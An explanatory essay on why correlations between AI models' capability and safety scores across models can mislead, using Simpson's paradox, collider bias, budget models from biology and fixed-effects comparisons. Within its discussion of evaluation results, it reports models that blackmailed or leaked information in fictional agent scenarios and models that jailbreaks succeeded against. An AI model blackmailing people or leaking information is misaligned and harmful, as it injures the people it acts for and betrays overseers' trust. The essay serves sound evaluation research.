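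Other cases don't involve a shared skill. Kievit and colleagues cite research in which children with higher IQs drank more alcohol as adults. Hardly anyone concludes that drinking raises intelligence, and experiments suggest the opposite. People avoid this mistake because they already know what alcohol does. Nobody knows as surely what a given kind of safety training does to a model, so the wrong inference is easier to make.

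A correlation near zero can also hide relationships within groups. Kievit and colleagues describe a study of 307 children and teenagers in which the thickness of the brain's outer layer had no overall correlation with intelligence. The correlation was negative in early childhood and moderately positive, about 0.3, in late childhood. Similarly, Sehwag and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between capability and safety across twelve models, but there could still be tradeoffs within some or all of those models.

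Comparing within groups doesn't always give the right causal answer either. Kievit and colleagues point out that the Berkeley admission rates for each faculty are still compatible with bias against women or against men, depending on who applied and why. They regard intervening on individuals as the most informative strategy. For example, testosterone and aggression correlate positively across people, but that correlation is compatible with any result from injecting someone with testosterone, including a fall in aggression. Researchers have to give the injection to find out. For AI models, the equivalent intervention is an ablation of the safety training.

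### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Each illiteracy rate in Robinson's state data is an average over people who all exist and whom the census counted, but a released AI model's scores come from the one variant its developer chose to release. The developer may have kept other variants, but most of those that would answer the question, such as the same model with half the safety training, were probably never made.

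Counting individuals was therefore a straightforward solution to Robinson's problem. The equivalent for models is to build the missing variants, which can be done only by a developer or someone else with the model's weights and enough computing power.

The missing variants also make η² ambiguous, because a model has no definite population of variants in the way that a state has a definite population of residents. A researcher who includes a variant trained to refuse every request will find much more variance within models than one who includes only variants that a company might plausibly sell. The 90% in the example above is therefore an assumption about which variants count as well as about models.

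### What one observation per model contains

A study with one variant per model doesn't give a clean estimate even of r_between. Hamaker (2024) shows why in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*. A cross-sectional correlation comes from measuring many people once each. Each person's score is their usual level plus a temporary deviation from, say, unusual tiredness, so the correlation reflects both the usual levels and the deviations. The formula is the same as Robinson's, with people as the groups and occasions as the members.

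For models, this result means that a released model's scores reflect both its general level and the particular variant its developer chose. With one observation per model, no calculation can separate the two. *Psychometric network models from time-series and panel data* states that a single cross-sectional study cannot reveal whether two variables vary together because people's averages do or because people's deviations from their own averages do. If 90% of the variance lies between models, an observed correlation of +0.64 could come from correlations of +0.80 between models and −0.80 within them, from +0.71 and 0, or from +0.62 and +0.80.

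Hamaker points out that the formula gives a weighted sum and not a weighted average, because the two weights can add up to less than 1. The cross-sectional correlation can then be closer to zero than both of its parts. These are four of Hamaker's worked examples:

| Share of variance between people, X | Share of variance between people, Y | Between-person correlation | Within-person correlation | Cross-sectional correlation |
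| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 0% | 0% | none | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Some safety tests may well resemble the second row. Capability depends mostly on the model, while resistance to jailbreaks may depend mostly on how much safeguard training the released variant received, which the developer could have set differently. If so, most of the variance in capability lies between models and most of the variance in safety lies within them. Both weights are then small, so the cross-model correlation will be weak even if the correlations between and within models are strong.

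Hamaker also warns that r_within is not the average of the correlations found in separate individuals. In the examples above, the correlation is 0.8 for half the people and 0.2 for the other half. The average is 0.5, but r_within is 0.32, because people whose scores fluctuate more count for more. (Robinson's paper loosely describes the within-area figure as an average of the areas' correlations, which is exact only in special cases.) If one developer tries very different amounts of safety training and another makes only small adjustments, the first developer's models will largely determine r_within. A single number for "the tradeoff within models" could then describe most of them poorly.

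Cross-model studies can reveal even less about the within-model relationship than Hamaker's result implies. That result treats the day of measurement as arbitrary, but developers don't release variants at random. If every developer releases only the safer variant, as in the earlier example, the correlation across models may not reflect the within-model relationship at all.

### When the models are nearly alike

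When the units in a study hardly differ from each other, the within-unit part can entirely determine the overall relationship, as in the last row of the table. Donzallaz and colleagues examined a case from research on quick decisions, in which psychologists test each person on an easy and a hard version of a task. They use the speed and accuracy of the answers to estimate how much more cautious the person becomes on the hard version, and how much more time the person spends on things other than deciding, such as pressing the button.

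In earlier simulations by Grange and Schuch, neither quantity changed for anyone, so there were no real differences between people. The estimates still correlated at about −0.70, because when the fitting procedure overestimates one quantity, it tends to underestimate the other. Donzallaz and colleagues show that this trade-off within each person's estimates had been mistaken for a difference between people. A statistical model that estimates the within-person and between-person levels together removed the false correlation.

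Something similar could happen in a comparison of the best current models. Suppose ten models would be equally capable and equally safe under the same settings, but each developer's recommended settings make its model slightly more or less cautious. The more cautious models refuse more harmful requests and also fail a few more ordinary tasks. A researcher would find a negative correlation between safety and capability across the ten models, but it would come from the settings rather than from differences in the underlying models. The correlation might still roughly indicate the tradeoff within each model.

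Donzallaz and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from earlier work on decision tasks, which is to interpret such correlations only if the observed differences between people are at least 2.5 to 5 times the variation within a person. The threshold may not apply to AI, but studies could easily report the same ratio for models by testing each one several times under different reasonable settings.

### Why methods for group data don't help

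Social scientists didn't simply give up on group data after Robinson. As *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* recounts, Leo Goodman worked out within a few years when group totals can reveal individual behaviour. His method, *ecological regression*, is easy to follow with the census example. Suppose natives have illiteracy rate b in every state and immigrants have rate a in every state. A state where a share x of the people are immigrants then has an overall rate of

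b + (a − b)x.

The method fits a straight line to the states' illiteracy rates plotted against x, the immigrant share of each state's population. The line's value at x = 0 estimates b, the rate among natives, and its value at x = 1 estimates a, the rate among immigrants. The method can fail because it assumes that each group's rate is the same in every state. In 1930, native illiteracy was probably lower in states with many immigrants, so the line slopes downwards and the method gives immigrants the lower rate.

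Adding the right variables can correct this kind of failure. In *Ecological Regression Versus Homogeneous Units*, Lichtman and Langbein attribute it to a statistical model that omits something related to both variables. They cite Hanushek, Jackson and Kain, who reanalyzed Robinson's data and added suitable controls to the state-level regression. The resulting estimate was very close to the individual-level difference in literacy between white and nonwhite people.

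These methods need group totals, which released models don't provide. A state's two percentages are calculated from counts of its residents, so they limit how many residents can have both properties. If 20 of 100 people are immigrants and 10 are illiterate, there can't be 11 illiterate immigrants. A released model's capability and safety scores don't limit the scores of a variant with less safety training in this way. A released model also has no equivalent of x, the share of a group's members with a given property.

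Morgenstern (1995), in *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology*, describes the information missing from group studies as the joint distribution of the variables within groups. The researcher knows how many people in each group have each property, but not how many have both. With released models, even the separate distributions within each model are missing. Controlling for factors such as training compute may improve a comparison between models, but it can't provide data on variants that nobody tested. Compressing one model to several sizes produces such variants, so a researcher can compare the pooled and within-model correlations directly.

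### Relationships that exist only between groups

Some group-level correlations reflect real effects. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises epidemiologists for believing that associations in individuals are intrinsically closer to the truth. For example, Harvard Medical School reports that when S. V. Subramanian and colleagues reanalysed Robinson's own data, they found that states with legal segregation in education had higher illiteracy among both Black and white people, with a larger effect on Black people. Because those laws applied to whole states, a study that compared only people within the same state could not have detected their overall effect.

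Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a relationship of this kind in language models. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, they tested whether models' answers depend on the reasoning they write out first. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if the answer depends on it, and reading faithful reasoning is a better way to monitor the model. The team gave four small models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages, replaced one word of the model's reasoning with its opposite, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell.

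On questions that mainly test knowledge, the probability fell further in languages where the models were less confident. Across the eight language averages, the correlation between confidence and reliance on reasoning was −0.97. Within a single language, the correlation averaged −0.01, so the models relied on the reasoning no more for their less confident answers than for others.

Resck and colleagues call this a Simpson's paradox and say it involves no contradiction. They explain it by saying that models learn fewer facts in languages with little training text, so they can recall fewer answers and have to work out more of them. The altered word shifted the answer's probability for 4% of these questions in English and 35% in Yoruba. A cause that acts on a whole language should produce a correlation between languages but need not produce one between answers in the same language.

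The evidence for this explanation is decent but not conclusive. It covers only eight languages, and two of them, Swahili and Yoruba, account for most of the spread in the amount of training text. Languages also differ in script and in how models split them into tokens. The correlation of −0.97 comes from the setting where confidence explained the most. Over all 216 combinations of measures and settings, the average size of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them, so the contrast is general but smaller on average than in that setting. The correlations within languages may be weak partly because the models were nearly certain of most answers, so their confidence varied little.

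A correlation between capability and safety across models could be real even if the amount of safety training has no effect on capability within any one model. Some cause that acts on whole models, such as a developer's budget, might improve both. Someone forecasting the behavior of next year's models would want to know about that cause. A fixed-effects regression that subtracts each model's average before relating the two scores would remove its effect, so finding no relationship that way wouldn't prove that the cross-model correlation was an accident.

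## How compute, effort and release decisions shape the correlation

Developers' budgets are a likely reason that safety and capability rise together across models. Biologists have seen the same problem in animals. In the wild, the animals with the most young often don't die soonest, even though each animal has limited food and energy, and whatever it uses to raise young it can't use to stay alive.

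Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this in *Acquisition and Allocation of Resources* (1986) with an example about families. A family that spends more on its house has less left for a car. Yet families with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars too, because some families have more money than others. Biologists call this idea the Y model because one stream of resources splits into two.

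### One budget, two uses

Suppose each AI developer has a budget A and spends a share B of it on capability and the rest on safety, so capability work gets C = AB and safety work gets S = A(1 − B). Write Ā and B̄ for the averages of A and B over developers, and σ_A and σ_B for the standard deviations. Suppose also that A and B are independent, so developers with larger budgets don't tend to spend a larger or smaller share on safety.

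The covariance of C and S has the same sign as their correlation. It equals E[CS] − E[C]E[S], and each piece is easy to work out:

- E[CS] = E[A²] · E[B(1 − B)] = (Ā² + σ_A²)(B̄(1 − B̄) − σ_B²)
- E[C]E[S] = Ā² B̄(1 − B̄)

Subtracting gives

cov(C, S) = B̄(1 − B̄)σ_A² − Ā²σ_B² − σ_A²σ_B².

The positive term grows as budgets become more unequal. The two negative terms grow as developers disagree more about how to divide a budget.

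Take an average budget of 10, an average capability share of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in the shares. If budgets have a standard deviation of 3, the covariance is 1.44 − 0.25 − 0.0225, or about 1.17. Dividing by the standard deviations of C (2.46) and S (0.80) gives a correlation of +0.60. Other spreads give very different answers:

| Spread of budgets | Spread of shares | Correlation |
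| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.05 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 0.05 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.11 |

In every row, a developer who moves one unit of spending to safety takes exactly one unit away from capability. Only the mix of developers changes from row to row.

Biologists often give the rule in words. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites*, for instance, states that a tradeoff shows up only when allocation varies more than acquisition. Comparing the two variations needs some care, because a budget is an amount and a share is a fraction. In the example, the correlation changes sign at a budget spread of about 1.26, so budgets that vary by about 13% around their average are enough to cancel out the effect of shares that vary by 5 percentage points.

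Real budgets vary much more than those of the imaginary developers, most of whom have between 7 and 13 units when the budget spread is 3. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as the model at the 5th. If compute is even a rough guide to the whole budget, a study of models of all sizes should find a positive correlation between safety and capability, however much of the budget safety requires. A study of ten leading models with similar budgets could find a negative correlation even if safety required the same amount.

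### What if safety and capability don't share a budget?

The example assumes that rich and poor developers divide their budgets in the same way on average. *How much energetic trade-offs limit selection?* (2021), a review of research on livestock, argues that this assumption is too restrictive for the range of strategies that animals use. It may well be too restrictive for companies too. If a developer with 13 units spends 10% on safety, it puts 1.3 units into safety and 11.7 into capability. If a developer with 7 units spends 30% on safety, it puts 2.1 into safety and 4.9 into capability. The developer with more capability then has less safety, even though its budget is almost twice as large. If the richer developer instead spends 25% on safety and the poorer one 15%, the relationship is positive and steeper than it would be with equal shares.

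A more basic assumption is that safety and capability compete for the same resources. Sometimes they surely do, since a researcher who spends a year preventing jailbreaks can't spend that year improving a model's mathematics. But a company might fund safety with money it would never have spent on capability, such as a legal or public relations budget. Some safety work might also make a model more useful, for example by making it follow instructions more reliably.

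If safety has a separate budget, putting more money into it takes nothing from capability. The correlation across models can still take either sign. It will be positive if rich companies have larger budgets for both, and negative if the companies keenest on capability happen to neglect safety. So a correlation of +0.60 could arise whether developers give up one unit of capability for each unit of safety or give up none.

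The monetary cost of safety is also different from the safety tax. Hiring safety staff may delay the next model without making the current one worse, while refusal training could make a model turn down harmless requests however rich its developer is. The Y model describes how resources are divided, so it doesn't predict how safety training changes a given model's scores. It does show how easily differences in developers' wealth can hide either the monetary cost or the safety tax.

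### Birds, scorpions and beetles

Biologists can test the idea by changing how many young an animal has to raise, which they have done mostly with birds. Nur (1988), in *The Cost of Reproduction in Birds*, explains why watching natural nests isn't enough. Parents with large families also differ in age, breeding time and territory quality, any of which could affect how long they live. Researchers can get around this problem by adding or removing chicks.

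In a 1975 study, Christopher Perrins and Dorian Moss changed the number of chicks in great tits' broods. *Adaptive Density Dependence of Avian Clutch Size* (Both, Tinbergen and Visser, 2000) recounts that birds with enlarged or reduced broods had lower evolutionary fitness than birds left with their natural number. Natural variation hides the loss of fitness from raising extra chicks, because a pair that lays many eggs is often a pair that can feed many chicks. Its success therefore doesn't show how another pair would do with the same number. The 2000 paper lists several later studies that agreed with the 1975 result and several that did not.

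Nur's own experiment with blue tits is closest to an ablation. Nur randomly assigned pairs 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 chicks and counted how many of the parents were seen again in later years. Over three years combined, females with 3 chicks survived more than twice as well as females with 15. There was no effect in one of the three years, and none for males. Reductions in survival like this are hard to detect even in experiments. Nur calculates that 1,000 birds in each group would be too few to establish a difference between 40% and 44% survival, though a difference of that size could matter for evolution.

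In the best modern test, *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, Winder, Simons and Burke (2025) compared 58 results from experiments that changed brood size with 20 results from natural nests. They measured how the log odds of a parent's survival changed with a proportional increase in the number of young, so a negative number means that parents with more young survived less well.

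| Kind of study | Effect on parents' survival | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural nests | +0.39 | +0.06 to +0.71 |
| Experiments | −0.27 | −0.50 to −0.04 |

Birds that naturally had more young survived better, but birds survived worse when researchers gave them extra young. This clearly shows that a correlation across individuals can have the opposite sign to the effect of a change. When Winder and colleagues measured in eggs instead of proportions, neither effect was clearly different from zero, but the difference between them remained.

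Winder and colleagues used the estimated cost to project how many offspring a bird would have in its lifetime, and found that the cost hardly mattered unless the bird had to raise more young than its species normally does. They also doubt that enlarging broods is a good test of tradeoffs in the wild, because it can push parents past their natural limits. In AI too, a hidden tradeoff can be real but small, and an experiment with an extreme amount of safety training may reveal a loss of capability that no sensible developer would accept.

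The bird example shows that individual differences can hide a tradeoff, and the Y model predicts more precisely when they will. Brown (2003), in *Offspring Size-Number Trade-Offs in Scorpions*, tested this prediction on 30 datasets from ten species. A mother scorpion can have many small offspring or fewer large ones. For each dataset, Brown calculated the correlation between the size and number of offspring, and the ratio of the variance in how mothers divided their investment to the variance in how much they invested in total. The higher this ratio, the more negative the correlation tended to be. Strong tradeoffs appeared where mothers invested similar amounts but divided them differently, as in the upper rows of the table of imaginary developers.

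Researchers can also measure the budget and adjust for it. *Effects of variation in resource acquisition* (2018) did this for burying beetles, which raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal. The number of larvae in a brood was unrelated to their size until the analysis included the resources that each female had acquired. Broods with more larvae then had smaller ones, but only among females with small carcasses. If AI is similar, making a model safer could reduce its capability a lot at a small developer and very little at a large one, and no single figure would describe both.

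### What else differs between developers

An AI developer's "budget" is shorthand for several things that affect how good its models are. Each could confound the correlation between safety and capability, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Mertens and colleagues related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times as much compute raised the log odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would take a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among those from the major developers.

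There is some evidence that scale also improves safety. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models control of a simulated hospital robot and sent them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Another language model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. Among models with downloadable weights, larger models were safer, and size was one of the two main predictors of safety. Size usually correlates with compute, though the two aren't the same.

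Release date was the other main predictor. Later models broke the principles less often, and Nakao and Takemoto used a regression to separate the effect of date from that of size. Later models are also more capable for a given amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that matching a score from the second half of 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023. A set of models from several years should therefore show a positive correlation between safety and capability, even if release date is the only link between them.

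**Data quality and staff skill.** Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. They suggest good datasets, fine-tuning methods, stronger models to learn from and engineering skill as reasons, but their data can't show how much each one contributes. It is plausible that skilled engineers with clean data also make safer models, but the study has no safety scores, so it provides evidence only about capability.

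Developers rarely publish how much safety work they do, so researchers have to infer it. In Nakao and Takemoto's test, the median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with downloadable weights. Part of that gap probably comes from extra safety work on the proprietary models, though the two groups also differ in size and date. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they adjusted for capability and found that developers still differ in safety.

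Whether safety work counts as a confounder depends on the question. It is one if the question is how making a model more capable affects its safety, because safety work raises safety scores and the companies that do the most of it may also have the most capable models. But if the question is how much safety work reduces capability, then safety work is the cause under study, and the other factors on the list are the confounders.

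Adjusting for confounders, as in the beetle study, works well only when they are measured accurately. In the example with a budget spread of 3, adjusting for the exact budget changes the correlation from +0.60 to −1, which reveals the tradeoff. But suppose researchers have only an estimate of each budget, with random errors. If 90% of the variance in their estimates reflects real differences between budgets, the adjusted correlation is about −0.25. At 80%, it is about +0.02, which no longer shows the tradeoff.

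A researcher with estimates that good would probably feel safe reporting that they had accounted for budgets. Actual estimates are likely to be worse, because many developers don't publish their training compute and nobody has a good measure of their staff's skill.

Mertens and colleagues also found large differences between models that compute, period and developer don't explain. After they allowed for these factors, the 90th-percentile model from the major developers still turned compute into scores 41 times as efficiently as the 10th-percentile model. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning choices as possible reasons. Any of these could also affect safety, so comparing two models from the same company may still be a poor substitute for comparing two variants of one model.

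### An argument over "Safetywashing"

Shashwat Goel, a doctoral student in Tübingen, raised the point about release dates and safety work with Ren and colleagues soon after their study came out. Goel, posting as shash42, was responding to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), an AI Alignment Forum post by Adam Khoja, Richard Ren and two of the study's other authors. The post promoted the study's advice about which safety problems to work on. According to Goel's *Curriculum Vitae*, Goel had worked on WMDP, the study's test of hazardous knowledge.

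Goel objected that the correlations reflect how AI has progressed so far more than they reflect the tests themselves. More capable models mostly came out later, when developers had more safety research to draw on, and this alone could make safety and capability rise together. If developers start removing weapons knowledge from their newest models, the negative correlation for a test like WMDP could become positive without any change to the questions. Goel added that people could game the method by choosing which models to include. For example, a test's creators could make it look less tied to capability by adding some models with a lot of safety training.

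Khoja defended the correlations as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models grow, but agreed that nobody should read them as an intrinsic or causal link. The correlations depend on the models and capability tests used, and Khoja did not claim they would hold for stronger models or new safety techniques.

Khoja also described the *model class*, an idea the authors had emphasised in an earlier draft. A model class is a group of models that developers made with the same mix of techniques, such as training on human feedback or removing dangerous knowledge. Khoja thought the method made most sense within one class, or even within one family of models. The authors had expected clear differences between base and chat models, but the differences they found were "smaller and less consistent".

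Khoja's concession seems right, and it matters little for the study's main purpose. Whatever its cause, a correlation is very useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a bigger model will automatically score better on a safety test. The concession is a bigger problem for the post's advice to leave highly correlated safety problems to capabilities researchers. If a score has been rising because of safety researchers' work, it may stop rising if they assume the progress is automatic and stop working on it.

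Restricting the comparison to one class of models removes some differences in safety techniques, but the models still differ in compute. For example, eight sizes of the same model family may have had similar safety training but used very different amounts of compute. Comparing them is a reasonable way to study the effect of scale, but it doesn't show how more safety training would change any of them.

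### Which models developers release

Developers chose to release each of the models in the comparison. Those choices can create a correlation between safety and capability that didn't exist among all the models they trained.

Suppose developers train nine models, one for each combination of a capability score of 40, 60 or 80 and a safety score of 40, 60 or 80. Across the nine, the correlation is exactly zero. Developers then release a model only if its two scores add up to at least 120:

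| | Safety 40 | Safety 60 | Safety 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability 40 | Unreleased | Unreleased | Released |
| Capability 60 | Unreleased | Released | Released |
| Capability 80 | Released | Released | Released |

Among the six released models, the correlation is −0.5, because a weak model is released only if it is very safe, and an unsafe one only if it is very capable. Statisticians call this effect collider bias, or Berkson's paradox. Raising the release threshold to 140 leaves three models, and their correlation is also −0.5.

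The effect depends on the release rule. If developers instead require at least 60 on each score separately, they release four models and the correlation stays at zero. A company with a firm minimum standard for safety would therefore create less of this bias than one that lets high capability make up for poor safety. Outsiders usually can't tell which rule a company follows or how many models it chose not to release.

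Release decisions can also lower the correlation while budgets raise it. A result near zero, such as the 0.10 that Sehwag and colleagues found, could come from two strong influences that cancel out. Researchers then select again when they choose which released models to test. When Wang and colleagues expanded one of their comparisons from 21 models to 40, the correlation between capability and a test of misaligned behaviour went from −0.45 to −0.16.

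Developers also choose which variant of each model to release, and this choice can produce a perfect positive correlation between safety and capability even when there is a real tradeoff between them. Nur modelled this kind of effect in birds. Each extra egg lowers a female's chance of survival, but females in better condition start with a higher chance, and each female lays the number of eggs that maximises her lifetime reproductive success. As a result, the females in the best condition lay the most eggs and still live longest.

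A simple version for AI works like this. Let a be a measure of a developer's resources, and suppose that reaching a safety score s leaves a capability score of

c = a − bs,

so that each point of safety costs b points of capability. Suppose too that the developer wants both and chooses s to make the product s × c as large as possible. The product is s(a − bs), which peaks at s = a/(2b), where capability is a/2. Both scores are proportional to a, so richer developers release models that are safer and more capable.

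With b = 1, a developer with a = 100 releases a model at (50, 50), and one with a = 140 releases a model at (70, 70). The correlation across released models is +1, even though each developer gave up a point of capability for every point of safety gained. The correlation would also be +1 for any other positive b.

The slope of the line through the released models depends on both b and how much the developers care about safety, so b can't be worked out from the slope alone. If developers maximise s^p × c, where a larger p means that they care more about safety, the slope is b/p. A large b with developers who care a lot about safety can therefore give the same line as a small b with developers who care only a little.

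## Comparisons within developers, model families and languages

Many differences between developers change little from one model to the next. A company that works hard on safety this year will probably do so next year, with many of the same staff. Comparing models from the same company should therefore remove some of the confounding that affects comparisons across the industry. Researchers have made such comparisons within companies, within families of related models, and within single models tested in several languages.

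### How fixed effects work

The standard method is *fixed effects*, which subtracts each group's average so that only differences inside groups count. Let x_ij be the capability score of model j from developer i, and y_ij its safety score. This regression separates the two relationships:

y_ij = a + β_B x̄_i + β_W (x_ij − x̄_i) + e_ij.

Here x̄_i is the developer's average capability, and e_ij is what the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The between slope, β_B, is how much safer a developer's models are on average when its average capability is one point higher. The within slope, β_W, is how much safer a model is when it is one point more capable than its developer's average. A fixed-effects regression estimates only β_W.

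Here are two imaginary developers with three models each:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Capability minus developer's average | Safety minus developer's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 40 | 60 | −10 | +2 |
| A2 | 50 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 60 | 56 | +10 | −2 |
| B1 | 70 | 90 | −10 | +2 |
| B2 | 80 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | 90 | 86 | +10 | −2 |

Developer B's models are on average 30 points more capable and 30 points safer than Developer A's, so the slope between developers is +1. Within each developer, models that are ten points more capable are two points less safe, a slope of −0.2. A single line fitted to all six models has a slope of +0.73, which is closer to the slope between developers because most of the variation in capability is between them.

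To see which confounders the method removes, suppose that safety really depends on capability, on something constant about the developer (c_i), and on something that changes from model to model (z_ij):

y_ij = βx_ij + c_i + z_ij + e_ij.

Subtracting each developer's averages gives

y_ij − ȳ_i = β(x_ij − x̄_i) + (z_ij − z̄_i) + (e_ij − ē_i).

The constant c_i drops out, even if nobody has measured it. This gives the method a big advantage over adjusting for an estimated budget, which can fail badly when the estimate is noisy. But z_ij remains, and it will bias the result if it tends to change with capability.

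Safety training is an example. Suppose a developer trains a new version of a model with more compute, which adds 10 points of capability, and more safety training, which adds 8 points of safety but removes 3 of capability. Capability rises from 70 to 77 and safety from 70 to 78. A fixed-effects regression on these two versions gives a slope of 1.14 points of safety per point of capability, even though the safety training itself reduced capability.

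Rohrer and Murayama (2023) explain the method in *These are not the effects you are looking for* with an example from psychology. Extraverts talk more and may also be happier, so talkative people could be happier even if talking doesn't improve anyone's mood. Comparing a person's talkative days with the same person's quiet days solves this problem, because the person is equally extraverted on both.

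They also list the conditions under which it works. A constant factor must have a constant effect, so the effect of a safety team that helps large models more than small ones won't cancel out completely. Past outcomes also must not influence the present cause. That condition could easily fail in AI, since a company whose last model misbehaved in public might hold back the capability of the next one.

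Groups whose members don't differ contribute nothing to a within-group estimate. This happened in *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual safety test for models that use software tools. Its regression gave each model its own fixed effect. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) never produced a harmful outcome, so they dropped out, leaving 174,928 observations from 27 models. Across those 27 models, the estimated odds of a violation were about 11 times as high with a neutral prompt as with an ethical one.

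### Within developers

In their audit of agent-safety tests, Wang and colleagues provide the best data on models from the same developer. They gave each model 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. The safety score is the share of decisions in which the model did neither. Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%.

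Among the original 21 models, more capable ones did worse. The researchers then added models in two stages:

| Models | Number | Correlation between capability and safety | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| Added in the first stage | 6 | +0.54 | |
| Added in the second stage | 13 | +0.01 | |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 | |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |

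(The original figure becomes −0.45 when the capability scores are put on the larger group's scale.)

Someone who looked only at the first 21 models might have reported a tradeoff, but the 19 new ones show no sign of it. The evidence of a change is also weak. The estimated change is +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78. Before the second stage, Wang and colleagues predicted that the correlation for all the models would be between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate was in the predicted range, but the interval included −0.44.

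In groups of 21 drawn from the larger set, with the same number of models per company as the original, the median correlation was −0.17, so a different mix of companies doesn't explain the shift on its own. Newer models may really be different, but there isn't enough data to establish that.

Resistance to jailbreaks correlated more positively with capability, at +0.08 among the original 21 models and +0.34 among 41 (interval +0.03 to +0.60). The interval for the change between the two correlations again includes zero.

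The −0.64 correlation that Wang and colleagues first took for a tradeoff was between AgentHarm scores and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly passes. The later figure of +0.02 isn't stable, since leaving out one company's models can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. Other correlations in the audit also weakened as the number of models grew. For example, the same R-Judge score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU results among the first nine models but only 0.16 among 20.

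Six companies had at least four models each, enough to calculate a correlation inside the company:

| Developer | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (8 models) | +0.64 | +0.59 |
| Anthropic (5 models) | +0.67 | +0.71 |
| Qwen (5 models) | +0.80 | −0.90 |
| Google (4 models) | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Meta (4 models) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral (4 models) | −0.40 | −1.00 |
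| Average, weighted by number of models | +0.26 | −0.14 |

In the table, more capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic are safer on both measures, while more capable models from Meta, Google and Mistral are less safe on both. One speculative explanation is that some companies increase their safety work as their models improve and others don't.

There are too few models to support that interpretation. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, and 18 of those give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation like Mistral's −1.00, whether positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve. None of the twelve correlations in the table passes the usual 5% test on its own. The averages near zero are compatible with no relationship anywhere, but also with strong relationships that differ between companies.

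The differences between companies are clearer. Wang and colleagues adjusted the safety scores for capability, then measured how much of the remaining variation lay between developers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.34 for blackmail and leaking and 0.57 for jailbreaks. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores, but their scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks are 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Fixed effects are useful because differences like these can otherwise dominate a comparison. But the adjustment uses only exam results, so some of what looks like a company's influence could be a kind of capability that MMLU and GPQA don't measure.

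The audit's clearest result about capability is that, among 20 of the original models, it correlated positively with success at 40 multi-step retail tasks (+0.60) and negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaks (−0.41). The difference between the two correlations is about 1.0, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Wang and colleagues didn't run the retail tasks on the newer models, so nobody knows whether the contrast holds for them.

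They call every analysis exploratory, because they planned each stage after seeing the results of the previous one, and they say that none of these comparisons is causal. They ran each model once per test. A model's blackmail score predicts its leaking score only moderately well, so the combined measure may not capture a single tendency. Some companies' models are also close together in capability, which makes any correlation within those companies hard to detect.

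### One model in ten languages

Comparing a model with itself lets a researcher keep many more factors the same. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on prompts for ten countries, written in each country's main language. Each country had 450 jailbreak prompts based on local crimes, laws and conflicts, such as a fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. Each also had 100 ordinary requests with a cultural mistake hidden in the details, which tested whether the model noticed it.

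They wanted to know whether general ability explained the differences in safety, so they also gave every model the same 500 exam questions in each language. Ten models and ten languages make 100 pairs. Across these pairs they correlated exam accuracy with the two safety measures. Then they removed the average of each model and the average of each language and did it again:

| | All 100 pairs | After removing model and language averages |
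| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and attack success (lower is safer) | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy and cultural sensitivity (higher is better) | +0.84 | +0.23 |

If x_ij is the accuracy of model i in language j, the adjusted accuracy is

x_ij − x̄_i − x̄_j + x̄,

where x̄_i is the model's average over languages, x̄_j is the language's average over models, and x̄ is the average of everything. The last term is there because subtracting both averages takes away the overall level twice. What remains is how much better or worse a model does in a language than its general standard and the language's general difficulty would suggest.

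More accurate models look safer in the raw figures, but after adjustment, models show almost no tendency to resist attacks better in the languages where they do unusually well on the exam. Some of the relationship between exam performance and cultural sensitivity remains, which makes sense because noticing a local taboo depends partly on knowing about it.

Subtracting each model's average also removes a possible bias in the test, if that bias is the same in every language. Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on certain OpenAI and Google models, so other models from those companies might be unusually vulnerable to them.

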